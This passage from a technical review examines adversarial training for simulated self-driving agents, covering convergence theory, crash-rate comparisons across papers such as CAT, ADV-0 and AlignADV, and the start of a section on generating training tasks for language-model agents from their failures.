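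Each cycle contains two crashes, so the longer buffer also halves the crash rate, from one episode in two to one in four. The agent crashes less often only because the generator's attacks lag behind the agent's behavior, and an up-to-date attack would still hit it at every point in the cycle.

Economists call this game matching pennies. In the simulations of *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic* (2020), players with a finite memory kept cycling because they forgot old plays. This happened even when they remembered 1,000 rounds, based each choice on a sample of 20 and made random mistakes 5% of the time. Players who sampled from an unlimited memory, with more weight on recent rounds, did not cycle.

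### Averages can settle when policies don't

Over a full cycle, the agent picks A and B equally often, as it would at equilibrium. This is an instance of a more general result about fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. Robinson proved in 1951 that in any zero-sum game with a finite table of payoffs, the players' average strategies converge to a solution, as *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) recounts. Under fictitious play, each side in the example would stay with A or B for longer and longer before switching, but the overall shares of A and B would each approach one half.

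A converging average is useful only if the developer deploys it, for instance by choosing a saved policy at random for each drive. Developers usually keep the final network, which in this example always makes the same predictable choice.

Neural networks weaken the guarantee further. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes counterfactual regret minimization, a method for zero-sum games. The method's average strategy approaches equilibrium, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. When a neural network approximates the calculation, its approximation error keeps the bound on the error from shrinking to zero.

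### ADV-0's convergence theorem

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* proves that an idealized version of ADV-0 converges. Let $V(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$, and let $Y$ be the adversary's movement, which helps determine the next state $s'$. The proof uses a robust Bellman operator, a rule that turns one estimate of $V$ into a new one:

$$(\mathcal{T}V)(s) = \max_a \min_{\mathcal{G}} \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \mathcal{G}}[V(s')] + \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\mathcal{G} \,\|\, \mathcal{G}_{\text{ref}}) \Big)$$

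The agent picks the action with the best worst-case outcome against the adversary, and the adversary is penalized for departing from ordinary traffic.

Write $Q(s,a,Y)$ for the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The minimization then has an exact solution, a soft minimum that gives the lowest values the most influence:

$$-\tau \log \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \mathcal{G}_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{Q(s,a,Y)}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

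Suppose two estimates, $V$ and $U$, differ by at most $d$ at any state. The corresponding values of $Q$ differ by at most $\gamma d$, because $Q$ discounts the next state. Neither the soft minimum nor the maximum can enlarge that difference, so

$$\|\mathcal{T}V - \mathcal{T}U\|_\infty \leq \gamma\, \|V - U\|_\infty$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest difference at any state. An operator that shrinks differences like this is called a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, applying it repeatedly leads to the same final $V$ from any starting point. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest error shrinks by at least 1% each time and halves within 69 applications.

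The discount factor causes the shrinking, which would happen even without the penalty because an ordinary minimum can't enlarge differences either. The penalty gives the adversary a single best response, which changes smoothly as the agent's expected returns change.

### What the theorem leaves unproved

The theorem assumes that the generator solves its problem exactly and that the agent's policy improvement is exact. ADV-0's real training loop approximates much of this.

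| In the theorem | In ADV-0's training |
|---|---|
| The generator finds the best distribution over all possible paths | A neural network learns from pairs drawn from 32 candidates |
| The agent makes an exact improvement at every state | A neural network takes gradient steps based on a limited number of drives |
| Returns are exact | A proxy estimates returns from up to five stored paths, which may be stale |
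| The adversary chooses afresh at every time step | The adversary follows one path, set before the episode |
| The penalty is part of the objective for both players | The penalty affects only the generator, and the agent learns from the ordinary driving reward |

The idealized version also goes wrong in the A/B game. Its operator takes the maximum over single actions and lets the adversary respond to each one, as if the adversary knew the car's manoeuvre before attacking. With a small penalty, the resulting value is close to 19, whereas the equilibrium value is 49.5. The result isn't an equilibrium, because the car could gain by switching manoeuvre. Taking the maximum over random mixtures of actions, which the paper's appendix also discusses, would fix this, and the operator would still be a contraction. The agent might still have several equally good policies, so only the value and the generator's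 strategy would have to be unique.

Alternating updates can also keep the contest from settling down. Suppose the car always picks A. A generator with the penalty attacks A more often than B, but still sometimes attacks B. The car's best reply is still to pick B every time, and the generator then attacks mostly B. If each side keeps playing its exact best reply to the other's latest strategy, they will cycle forever despite the penalty. The operator avoids this because it takes the generator's reply into account before the agent chooses. ADV-0's training loop instead holds one player fixed while the other learns.

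There is therefore no proof that ADV-0's actual updates reach an equilibrium, that either player eventually stops changing, or that the final policy is close to the max-min solution. The two-million-step runs were stable, but this doesn't establish any of these, because players can keep cycling without diverging, as they do in the A/B game.

Regularizing both players can stop the cycle. Suppose the agent gets a bonus for randomness (entropy regularization) and the prior gives both attacks equal probability. If the agent's bonus and the generator's penalty each have a temperature of 40 points, every exchange of best replies reduces the distance from a 50/50 split by at least 42%. At 10 points, the players still cycle. *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses entropy regularization for both players, with a separate temperature for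 each.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which trains models that grade steps of reasoning, proves convergence for a game in which both sides are regularized. Under that condition, two optimizers designed for games reduce the error by at least a constant factor at each step. But the paper warns that an equilibrium between policies may not correspond to any single set of network weights, and that gradient-based training may not find the equilibrium.

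### Convergence in environment design

In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) give what they describe as the field's first convergence guarantee. Earlier work such as PAIRED proved what an agent could do at an equilibrium but not that training would reach one.

Their adversary doesn't build scenarios. It starts with a fixed, finite list and learns how often to use each one. Let $y_i$ be the probability of scenario $i$, and $s_i(x)$ the regret in that scenario of an agent with parameters $x$. The objective is

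$$\min_x \max_y\ \sum_i y_i\, s_i(x) + \alpha \mathcal{H}(y)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the distribution and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The entropy term spreads training over several scenarios and gives the adversary exactly one best distribution for any agent. The adversary also learns much faster than the agent, so it stays close to that distribution while the agent changes slowly.

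Monette and colleagues prove that at some point in training the agent reaches a policy that small changes can barely improve, even when the adversary responds optimally. This policy could still be far from the best possible one. They don't prove that the final policy will be as good as the best one reached during training, and they leave that question to future work. Halving the permitted error can multiply the bound on the number of updates by 16.

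In principle the theorem could apply to CAT, whose frozen traffic model produces only about 12,800 paths over 400 scenes. But the algorithm scores every scenario before each update, so one update would take about 12,800 drives, more than the roughly 11,000 episodes in a million-step run. Scores based on stored paths would take much less computation, but the proof requires unbiased estimates. The theorem doesn't cover ADV-0 because its generator keeps producing new paths.

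The practical version of the algorithm also departs from the theory by using PPO and, in most tests, replacing low-scoring scenarios with new ones. It beat earlier methods on two of three benchmarks. The largest gain came only when learnability replaced regret as the score. With that change, the game is no longer zero-sum and the guarantee no longer holds. But on mazes where exact regret was available, regret gave by far the best results on the hardest solvable levels.

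*SPADE* (2026) proves a newer result about a contest between a designer of software environments and a language-model agent. At any equilibrium in which neither side randomizes, the agent has zero regret in every environment. Such equilibria exist because the theorem's assumptions guarantee a single policy that is optimal in every environment. The A/B game has no such policy, since each manoeuvre fails against one of the attacks. The theorem also doesn't establish whether training reaches an equilibrium.

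### Making the attacks less predictable

The simplest stabilizer in ADV-0 is the temperature it uses to choose among candidate attacks. The A/B game suggests why the moderate setting of 0.1 worked best. Suppose the program rescales returns to between 0 and 1, and the agent picks A 55% of the time. At a temperature near zero, the generator always attacks A, so a tiny shift in the agent's preference can make it switch to always attacking B. At 0.1, the generator attacks A 68% of the time, which still gives the agent a reason to use A less. At 5, it attacks A 50.4% of the time, so the agent learns almost nothing about its weakness.

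*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* describes the moderate setting as automatic regularization but doesn't report whether old attacks and mistakes returned, so the benefit may be unrelated to cycling.

### Training against several adversaries

Another remedy is to make the agent face several opponents, so that a counter to one isn't enough. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean that way and may fall when the wind stops. Adding random noise to the adversary's actions doesn't help much, because the gusts roughly cancel out. The robot needs to learn that a strong, steady wind could come from either side.

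Simulated robots trained against one, three or five adversaries that disturbed their movements. Each episode used one adversary, picked at random at the start, and each adversary learned only from its own episodes. The robots were then tested with altered friction on different body parts. The table shows average rewards over ten training runs.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
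| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against three adversaries instead of one raised the Hopper's reward by 75%, but the Ant's by only 2%. Vinitsky and colleagues also tested agents against adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained with one adversary did well against their own but very badly against those from other runs, while agents trained with three held up against unfamiliar ones. A new adversary can therefore easily defeat an agent that finished training with a high reward.

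Vinitsky and colleagues don't know why populations of adversaries help. Several adversaries might approximate the random mixture that an equilibrium requires, or a larger group might be more likely to contain a strong opponent. Results on the Hopper, though, tended to decline beyond three adversaries. With a fixed training budget, each additional adversary leaves less training for the others.

Keeping an archive of past opponents also provides variety and takes less computation. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Digital Red Queen* using Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. In each round, a language model repeatedly modified programs to find one that could beat the winners of previous rounds. Training against up to ten past winners instead of only the latest reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles, in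 which program $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, by 77%.

Despite the cycles, and even with only the latest winner as an opponent, successive programs got better at beating human-written programs they had never faced. Similarly, a driving agent might cycle between two responses to cut-ins while its general driving improved.

An archive for the agent would store past attacks, whereas CAT's buffer stores the agent's past paths for the generator to use. Each attack is a single path, so the archive would need little storage. Occasional practice against old attacks could also reduce forgetting. AlignADV already stores some past attacks, but the agent rarely returns to them.

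### Letting the car lead

The agent could also account for the generator's reply before changing its own policy. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Stackelberg Driver Model for Continual Policy Improvement in Scenario-Based Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving*, use a Stackelberg game in which the car is the leader and the surrounding traffic is the follower. In the A/B game, the generator will attack whichever manoeuvre the leader uses more often, so a leader that can randomize does best with an even split and has no reason to move away from it.

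Let $L_c$ and $L_t$ be the losses of the car and the traffic, with parameters $\theta$ and $\psi$. The car's update follows the total derivative

$$\nabla_\theta L_c - \nabla_\theta \nabla_\psi L_t \left[\nabla_\psi^2 L_t\right]^{-1} \nabla_\psi L_c$$

The first part is the ordinary gradient, which treats the traffic as fixed. The rest estimates how the traffic's best response would shift if the car changed its policy, and how that shift would affect the car.

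Niu and colleagues add three safeguards. They first train the car in ordinary traffic, then usually update it five times for each update of the traffic. They also penalize the traffic for creating situations too hard for the current car. They trained on highway scenes with five other vehicles and compared several forms of the game. The table shows how often the trained cars crashed in ordinary rule-based traffic, averaged over three runs.

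| Training | Crash rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, no adversary | 12.4% |
| Car leads, traffic follows | 15.7% |
| Car and traffic learn simultaneously | 57.0% |
| Car and traffic take turns | 61.5% |
| Traffic leads, car follows | 80.3% |

The traffic-led version lacked both the penalty and the 5:1 update ratio, but these differences don't seem to explain its poor result. Removing the penalty from the car-led version gave a crash rate of 16.1%, and updating both sides equally often gave 17.9%. Which side leads therefore seems to matter a great deal, although training with no adversary gave a slightly lower crash rate in ordinary traffic.

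The adversarial training cut the car's crash rate against the traffic it produced from 33% before the contest began to 13% afterwards. But the other vehicles also hit one another in more than half of the episodes, so many of the attacks were poor imitations of real traffic. When both sides learned simultaneously or took turns, such collisions happened in over 90% of episodes. The cars trained in these ways crashed less often against their own traffic mainly because the episodes ended before anything could reach them.

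The 5:1 ratio seems to conflict with the theorem of Monette and colleagues, which requires the adversary to learn faster than the agent. The difference may arise because their adversary only changes the probabilities of existing scenarios, whereas the traffic in the Stackelberg Driver Model learns new behaviour and can become too difficult for the car. Updating the traffic less often gives the car time to catch up, but the traffic may then be far from the best response that the car's update assumes.

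Niu and colleagues also tested cars from different stages of training against traffic from different stages, which is a good way to look for cycles. Newer traffic caused more crashes for every car they tested, whereas in a cycle it would sometimes have been easier for an older car. It is less clear that the cars improved. They conclude that the cars improved steadily, but they also describe the cars' crash rate against the same traffic as remaining "elevated", which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

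## Do agents trained this way perform better?

In all four main sets of simulated driving experiments, agents that practised against adversarial traffic crashed less often than agents that practised only on recorded traffic. The experiments give weaker evidence that tailoring the traffic to the agent's recent behaviour helps, because most of their comparisons change several things at once.

### Crash rates in four sets of experiments

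All four used the MetaDrive simulator and scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and tested agents on scenes not used in training. The table shows the share of test drives that ended in a crash. For ADV-0, each figure is an average over ordinary traffic and attacks from four generators: ADV-0, CAT, SAGE and a fixed rule that blocks the agent's route.

| Method | Training / test scenes | Learning algorithm and runs | Test traffic | No adversary | Comparison method | Full method |
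|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 400 / 100 | TD3, number of runs not stated | Ordinary | 19.89% | 17.15% (open-loop) | 13.43% |
| CAT | 400 / 100 | TD3, number of runs not stated | Attacks by CAT | 43.33% | 36.96% (open-loop) | 28.15% |
| SAGE | 300 / 70 | TD3, several runs | Attacks by SAGE | 44% | 37% (CAT) | 31% |
| ADV-0 | 400 / 100 | Six algorithms, five runs each | Average of five kinds | 32.0% | 27.9% (CAT), 25.8% (ADV-0 without generator learning) | 24.0% |
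| AlignADV | 382 / 98 | TD3, "multiple" runs | Ordinary | 18.65% | 15.95% (CAT) | 11.80% |
| AlignADV | 382 / 98 | TD3, "multiple" runs | Adversarial | 40.31% | 35.77% (CAT) | 31.37% |

In all four papers, agents trained with CAT crashed less often than agents trained without an adversary, but the size of the reduction varied. In ordinary traffic, CAT lowered the crash rate by 6.5 percentage points in Zhang and colleagues' original tests, 5 points in Nie and colleagues' tests, 5 points for TD3 agents in the ADV-0 experiments, and 2.7 points in Mei and colleagues' AlignADV tests. Against attacks generated by CAT, the reduction was 15 points in the original tests, 16 in Nie and colleagues' tests, and 11 for ADV-0's TD3 agents.

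Crash rates from different papers are hard to compare directly, because the agents differ. Zhang and colleagues' car senses its surroundings with 72 simulated laser beams and loses 1 point for a crash. ADV-0's car has 30 beams and loses 10 points. AlignADV's crash rate of 11.80% therefore doesn't show that it trains safer agents than ADV-0, whose agents crashed in 15.9% of drives in ordinary traffic.

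The test sets are also small, with about 100 scenes, so one scene is worth about one percentage point. The spreads in these papers mostly measure how much results vary between training runs, all tested on the same scenes. For a crash rate near 15%, the choice of 100 scenes adds a standard error of about 3.6 points. Some of this error cancels when two agents drive the same scenes, but a difference of 2 or 3 points could still change with a new test set.

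The benefit also depends on the learning algorithm. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* gives separate results for six algorithms. PPO agents trained with CAT crashed in 28.8% of test drives, compared with 35.4% for PPO agents trained without an adversary. GRPO, a relative of PPO, scores each attempt relative to several others in the same scenario. With GRPO, the two rates were almost equal (27.1% and 27.8%), and in ordinary traffic the CAT-trained agents crashed slightly more often (19.7% compared with 18.0%).

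### Fewer crashes or less driving?

An agent can lower its crash rate by driving slowly or stopping early. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, for example, the agent trained against the fixed rule crashed in 15.6% of drives in ordinary traffic, less often than the agent trained with open-loop CAT. In adversarial traffic it crashed in 30.3%, close to the 28.2% for closed-loop CAT. But it completed only 62% of its route on average in ordinary traffic and 57% in adversarial traffic, compared with 72% and 68% for the closed-loop agent.

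Dividing the crash rate by the share of the route completed gives a rough number of crashes per full route. In ordinary traffic, the figure is 0.27 for the agent trained without an adversary, 0.25 for both the fixed rule and open-loop CAT, and 0.19 for closed-loop CAT. Closed-loop CAT is still clearly better, but the other two forms of adversarial training have little advantage over training on recorded traffic.

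The same calculation isn't reliable for open-loop CAT in adversarial traffic, because Zhang and colleagues report the same route completion, 63.48% ± 1.46%, for the open-loop agent and the agent trained without an adversary. Two independent measurements would hardly ever match that closely, so one of the entries is probably a copying error.

CAT looks worse in Nie and colleagues' tests against SAGE's attacks. The CAT-trained agent crashed less often than the agent trained on recorded traffic, but its return, which it was trained to maximize, was lower (37.70 compared with 41.32). It also drove 22% slower and completed 58% of its route instead of 62%.

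| Training traffic | Return | Crashes | Route completed | Crashes per full route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 45.14 | 31% | 69% | 0.45 |
| CAT | 37.70 | 37% | 58% | 0.64 |
| Fixed rule | 32.99 | 33% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Recorded traffic only | 41.32 | 44% | 62% | 0.71 |

The ADV-0 experiments found the opposite for return. Against SAGE's attacks, CAT-trained agents had an average return of 41.41, compared with 37.68 for agents trained without an adversary. This may again be partly because CAT followed the same gradual schedule of attacks as the other methods in those experiments.

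### Tests against unfamiliar attacks

Testing an agent only against the generator that trained it may overestimate the agent's safety. Nie and colleagues therefore also tested their agents against attacks from CAT and the fixed rule. The table gives the crash rates.

| Training traffic | Attacks by SAGE | Attacks by CAT | Attacks by the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 31% | 30.7% | 33.4% |
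| CAT | 37% | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Fixed rule | 33% | 34.8% | 29.3% |
| Recorded traffic only | 44% | 45.4% | 46.1% |

The safest agent against each generator was the one trained with it. CAT's lead over SAGE on CAT's own attacks is 0.9 points, much less than the reported spread of 4 to 5 points, but the fixed rule's lead on its own attacks is 4.1 points. The adversarially trained agents' average crash rates against the other two generators are 32% for SAGE, 34% for the fixed rule and 38% for CAT. All three are well below the 45% for the agent trained on recorded traffic, so some of what the agents learned carries over to other attacks.

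Zhang and colleagues' adversarial test may favour closed-loop CAT in the same way. The test uses CAT to generate attacks aimed at the path each trained agent has just driven. The closed-loop agent trained on attacks of this kind, while the open-loop agent trained on attacks aimed at a human driver's path. Familiarity with such attacks could therefore account for some of the 8.8-point difference, but it can't explain the 3.7-point difference in ordinary traffic, where neither agent faces an attack.

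The ADV-0 experiments tested more combinations, with five ways of training and five kinds of test traffic. The next table shows crash rates averaged over the six learning algorithms.

| Training method | Ordinary traffic | Attacks by ADV-0 | Attacks by CAT | Attacks by SAGE | Attacks by the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |
| ADV-0 without generator learning | 16.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% |
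| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
| Fixed rule | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% |

ADV-0's agents had the lowest crash rate in every column. The paper attributes this to rival methods often doing well against their own attacks but worse against others. Its averages don't fit this, since the agents trained with CAT and with the fixed rule each came fourth out of five against their own generator. The same holds for TD3 alone, the algorithm in Nie and colleagues' tests, so an agent's advantage against its own generator isn't a general rule.

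In an exception to the averages, TD3 agents trained with ADV-0 crashed more often in ordinary traffic than those trained with CAT (18.7% compared with 16.0%), although they completed more of their routes. The spread between runs is about 3 percentage points for both methods, so the difference in crash rates may be due to chance.

ADV-0's comparison leaves out agents trained with SAGE because, according to the paper, SAGE adds its own schedule of difficulty, even though the other adversarial methods in the comparison already share a schedule. Mei and colleagues compared AlignADV only with CAT and recorded traffic. SAGE, ADV-0 and AlignADV each improved on CAT under their own test conditions, but we can't tell from these papers which of the three trains the best driver.

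### How much comes from following the agent?

In both ordinary and adversarial traffic, CAT's open-loop version achieves about 42% of closed-loop CAT's total reduction in crashes. The remaining 58% may not come entirely from adapting to the agent's recent episodes, because the two versions differ in more than how recent their information is.

Open-loop CAT aims its attacks at the recorded human driver's path, so many of them could miss even an agent that had stopped learning. A fixed set of attacks aimed at the agent's own early driving might therefore recover part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such a set.

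The closed-loop agent also faces a greater variety of attacks. Open-loop CAT prepares one attack for each of the 400 training scenes and never changes it, while closed-loop CAT can choose a new one whenever the buffer changes. An agent trained on several fixed attacks per scene might do better than the open-loop agent just because the attacks would be harder to memorize.

Results from Adv-BMT suggest that the variety of scenarios matters. With eight seeds per agent, Liu and colleagues found only a slight gain from generating scenarios adaptively instead of using a fixed set. Adv-BMT's attacks in a single scene vary much more than CAT's, so a fixed set of them may already contain much of the variety that CAT gets by adapting to the agent. Inexperience with closed-loop training is unlikely to explain the small gain, because two of Adv-BMT's developers, Zhenghao Peng and Bolei Zhou, also helped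 develop CAT.

ADV-0 provides a cleaner test of one part of the process, training the traffic model. The baseline keeps the traffic model fixed but still uses the agent's recent paths to choose attacks. Training the traffic model as well lowered the average crash rate from 25.8% to 24.0%, though most of this gain came from a single learning algorithm.

| Learning algorithm | Without generator learning | With generator learning | Reduction in points |
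|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 23.7% | 23.5% | 0.2 |
| PPO | 25.4% | 24.8% | 0.6 |
| PPO-Lag | 25.3% | 23.6% | 1.7 |
| SAC | 24.3% | 22.5% | 1.8 |
| SAC-Lag | 24.8% | 23.9% | 0.9 |
| TD3 | 31.4% | 25.5% | 5.9 |

PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag are versions of PPO and SAC that also try to keep safety violations below a limit. Excluding TD3, the average reduction is only 1.0 point. TD3's results without generator learning varied unusually widely between runs, with an average standard deviation of 5.9 points, so its large gain may partly reflect a few bad runs.

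The effect on return was more consistent across algorithms. For all six, agents trained against the learning generator earned a higher average return over the five kinds of test traffic than agents trained without it. When a trained traffic model, which is a stronger adversary, replaced the original one, their average return fell by 2.5%, compared with 4.9% for the other agents.

TD3's unusual results also make it harder to generalize from the test of the generator trained only on the untrained agent's mistakes, because that test used only TD3. Training the generator had little effect with PPO or GRPO, so leaving it fixed might hurt the agent's performance much less with those algorithms.

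The TD3 test also included AILP-Traj, another adaptive generator, which learns to imitate recorded traffic while giving more weight to paths that would reduce the current agent's return. Agents trained with it crashed in 29.1% of test drives, compared with 31.4% for ADV-0 without generator learning and 25.5% for full ADV-0. The result supports training the generator on the agent's current weaknesses, but the two generators' learning methods differ in too many ways for the test to show why full ADV-0 did better.

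### No test of the age of episodes alone

None of the papers on CAT, SAGE, ADV-0 and AlignADV trains otherwise identical agents while changing only the age of the episodes that the generator reads. Several of their experiments come close:

- Zhang and colleagues compared one stored path with five, but didn't train agents with both buffer sizes.
- The ADV-0 experiments compared fresh labels with labels from the untrained agent. However, the generator with old labels also stopped learning before the agent's training began, while ADV-0's generator continued.
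- Mei and colleagues' comparison of past results with predicted failure changed more than the age of the information, because the predictor also had help from two expert policies.

The ADV-0 experiments kept the buffer at five paths throughout, and these papers don't show whether a buffer of 20 old paths would train agents just as well as one of five recent paths, or much worse. The experiments support using the agent's own behaviour more strongly than they support using its latest behaviour.

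### Does the agent learn faster?

Mei and colleagues report that AlignADV needs up to 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT. AlignADV's crash rate in ordinary traffic fell below 16% after 564,274 steps, while CAT's took 950,002. Agents trained on recorded traffic didn't reach that rate within the million steps allowed.

The choice of threshold favours AlignADV, because it measures how long CAT took to get close to its final crash rate of 15.95%. In adversarial traffic, the threshold of 36% was also close to the final rate of 35.77%, and AlignADV reached it in 31% fewer steps. In ordinary traffic, AlignADV needed 32% fewer steps to reach 75% route completion. A fuller comparison would give the savings at several crash rates, including some that CAT reaches early.

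The figures also exclude preparation. The expert must drive 12,224 times to check 32 candidate paths in each of the 382 training scenes, which takes about a million simulation steps if every drive runs its full length. AlignADV also needs two trained expert policies and many drives by saved agents to train its predictor. A laboratory that trains dozens of agents could reuse this preparation, but for a single agent it would take more simulation than AlignADV saves.

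### Results from other groups

SAGE, ADV-0 and AlignADV come from overlapping teams, with Wei Ma and Jian Sun on all three. The papers also share a simulator, a dataset and similar design choices, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent studies would be. In each paper, the team that developed the newer method also ran the competing method, CAT. ADV-0's code isn't public, which makes its results harder for others to check.

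Benjamin Stoler and his colleagues, a separate group, built a generator called SEAL. It uses a learned score to choose attacks and an adversary that reacts during the episode with human-like driving skills. They report that training with SEAL improved the agent's success by more than 20% over earlier methods, in tests that included both recorded and generated traffic. This supports adversarial training with more realistic opponents, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using recent episodes.

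In *RCG* (2025), Stoler, Yang and colleagues replaced the hand-written scoring rules in two existing generators with a learned measure. They trained a network on a large collection of ordinary driving, then refined it on a small set of real crashes whose paths they had extracted from video. The agents' success improved by an average of 9.2% across seven test settings. The rest of each generator stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of its main idea, the scoring rule, better than most in the field do. The result suggests that the kind of danger an agent practises matters, whether or not the generator adapts closely to the agent.

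### Would the gains carry over to real roads?

No agent in these experiments drove a real car. The closest test is in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, which searched another 500 Waymo scenes for difficult traffic that no generator had altered. It selected scenes with less than 0.4 seconds to a collision, vehicles crossing the same point less than a second apart, hard braking or other abrupt movement, or rare patterns of movement. The agents then drove these scenes in MetaDrive without further training.

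| Training method | Near misses | Time needing very hard braking | Average shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 63% | 34% | 0.99 s |
| CAT | 83% | 45% | 0.83 s |
| Fixed rule | 74% | 49% | 0.86 s |
| Recorded traffic only | 90% | 70% | 0.59 s |

These figures come from tests in which the other vehicles reacted to the agent. Very hard braking means slowing by more than 6 metres per second every second to avoid a collision. When the traffic followed the recording instead, near misses fell to 61% for ADV-0, 75% for CAT and 85% for the agent trained without an adversary, and the three methods kept the same order.

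The test is useful because its scenes don't come from any of the training generators, but the stated percentages imply only 16 to 37 scenes in each category. A near miss is a drive that comes dangerously close to a collision without having one, so an agent could reduce its near misses by crashing more often. ADV-0's longer time to collision makes that unlikely, but the results don't include the crash rates that would confirm it.

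The same paper tested whether ADV-0 could improve planners that had learned by imitating human drivers. Fine-tuning lowered the average crash rate from 35.7% to 26.3% for PlanTF, which scores several possible paths, and from 39.6% to 30.5% for SMART, which generates a path piece by piece. In ordinary traffic the reductions were only 2.1 and 2.5 points. Fine-tuning also gave both planners a new reward that directly penalizes collisions and leaving the road. The paper did not include a planner fine-tuned with that reward in ordinary traffic alone, so some of the improvement may come from the reward rather than the adversary.

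A theorem in the paper connects performance in adversarial traffic with performance in real traffic. Let $J_{\text{adv}}$ be the agent's return against the generator, $J_{\text{real}}$ its return in real traffic, and $V_{\max}$ the highest possible value of a state. The theorem assumes that real traffic stays within a limited distance of the original traffic model and gives

$$J_{\text{real}} \geq J_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\mathcal{G}_\psi \,\|\, \mathcal{G}_{\text{ref}})\right]}$$

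With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction is about 140 times $V_{\max}$, so the bound guarantees a positive return only if the average divergence is below about 0.00005. Changing a 50/50 choice between two paths to 50.5/49.5 already reaches that limit. A generator that changes traffic enough to be useful will almost certainly exceed it, so the evidence for transfer has to come from experiments.

Those experiments cover a narrow part of driving. A test set of 100 nine-second scenes contains 15 minutes of traffic. The adversaries are all vehicles, never pedestrians or cyclists, and the agents receive measured positions and distances instead of camera images. ADV-0 also tested the best saved version of its agents, not the final one. That could hide a decline late in training, including the cycling that can occur when an agent and a generator compete. The main ADV-0 experiments use 400 scenes for training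 and the other 100 for testing, which leaves none for choosing the best version separately. If the choice used the test scenes, the reported crash rates are somewhat too low.

The agents are also far from safe enough to drive on public roads. Even the best crash in more than a tenth of ordinary test scenes, although these scenes are more demanding than typical driving and the recorded vehicles can't get out of the way. Agents at this level make many common mistakes for a generator to find. A car that handles nearly everything would fail only in very rare situations, so its recent episodes would contain few failures to learn from. These experiments don't show how well the method would work for such a car.

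## How are new tasks for language-model agents made from their recent failures?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, for example to search a database, edit a file or issue a refund. The loop from simulated driving also works for these agents, but the episodes and scenarios take a different form. An episode is a transcript of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. A scenario is a task, which consists of a request, the available tools and data, and a checker that determines whether the agent succeeded. Some tasks are just mathematics problems, and their transcripts contain only the model's reasoning and answer.

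The generator is usually a second language model, which can find many kinds of mistakes in a transcript, while CAT can only look for collisions with the agent's stored paths. For example, if the agent disputed only some of the wrong charges on a customer's cards, the generator can write a new task that makes the same mistake easy to repeat.

More can also go wrong with a written task than with a driving scenario, because each written task comes with its own definition of success. A driving simulator detects a crash whichever path the generator picks. If a written task's reference answer is wrong, training rewards the agent for mistakes.

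### Why half-solved tasks teach the most

Most of these systems train with GRPO or a close relative, which compares a group of attempts at the same task, often eight. Attempt $j$ with reward $R_j$ gets the advantage

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets −0.4. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing.

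If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. This is 99% when $p$ is 0.5, 57% when it is 0.1 or 0.9, and 8% when it is 0.01. A fixed set of tasks can therefore waste much of the training. In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent on 30 fixed airline tasks, and in 57% of the groups, the attempts all succeeded or all failed.

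Some generators only count successes and adjust the difficulty until the agent succeeds about half the time. Others also use the content of the failures.

### Using the content of failures

*EnvGen* (2024) introduced an early version of this method for agents in two video games. A language model wrote settings for new game environments, and a small neural network trained in them. The language model then revised the settings to give the network more practice in its weaker skills. In the same year, WebRL applied a similar idea to language models that use websites. According to *WEBSERV* (2025), a paper on training web agents, WebRL's agents generate new tasks from their earlier attempts.

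Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, generated mathematics problems. Their model first trains on an ordinary set of problems while the program records its accuracy on each one in every pass through the set. A problem counts as a weakness if the accuracy $a_t$ never reaches 50% and tends to fall:

$$\max_t a_t < 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{slope}(a_1, \dots, a_T) < 0$$

Taken literally, this rule leaves out problems that the model never solves, because its accuracy on them stays at zero. Liang and colleagues' description suggests that they meant to include these problems.

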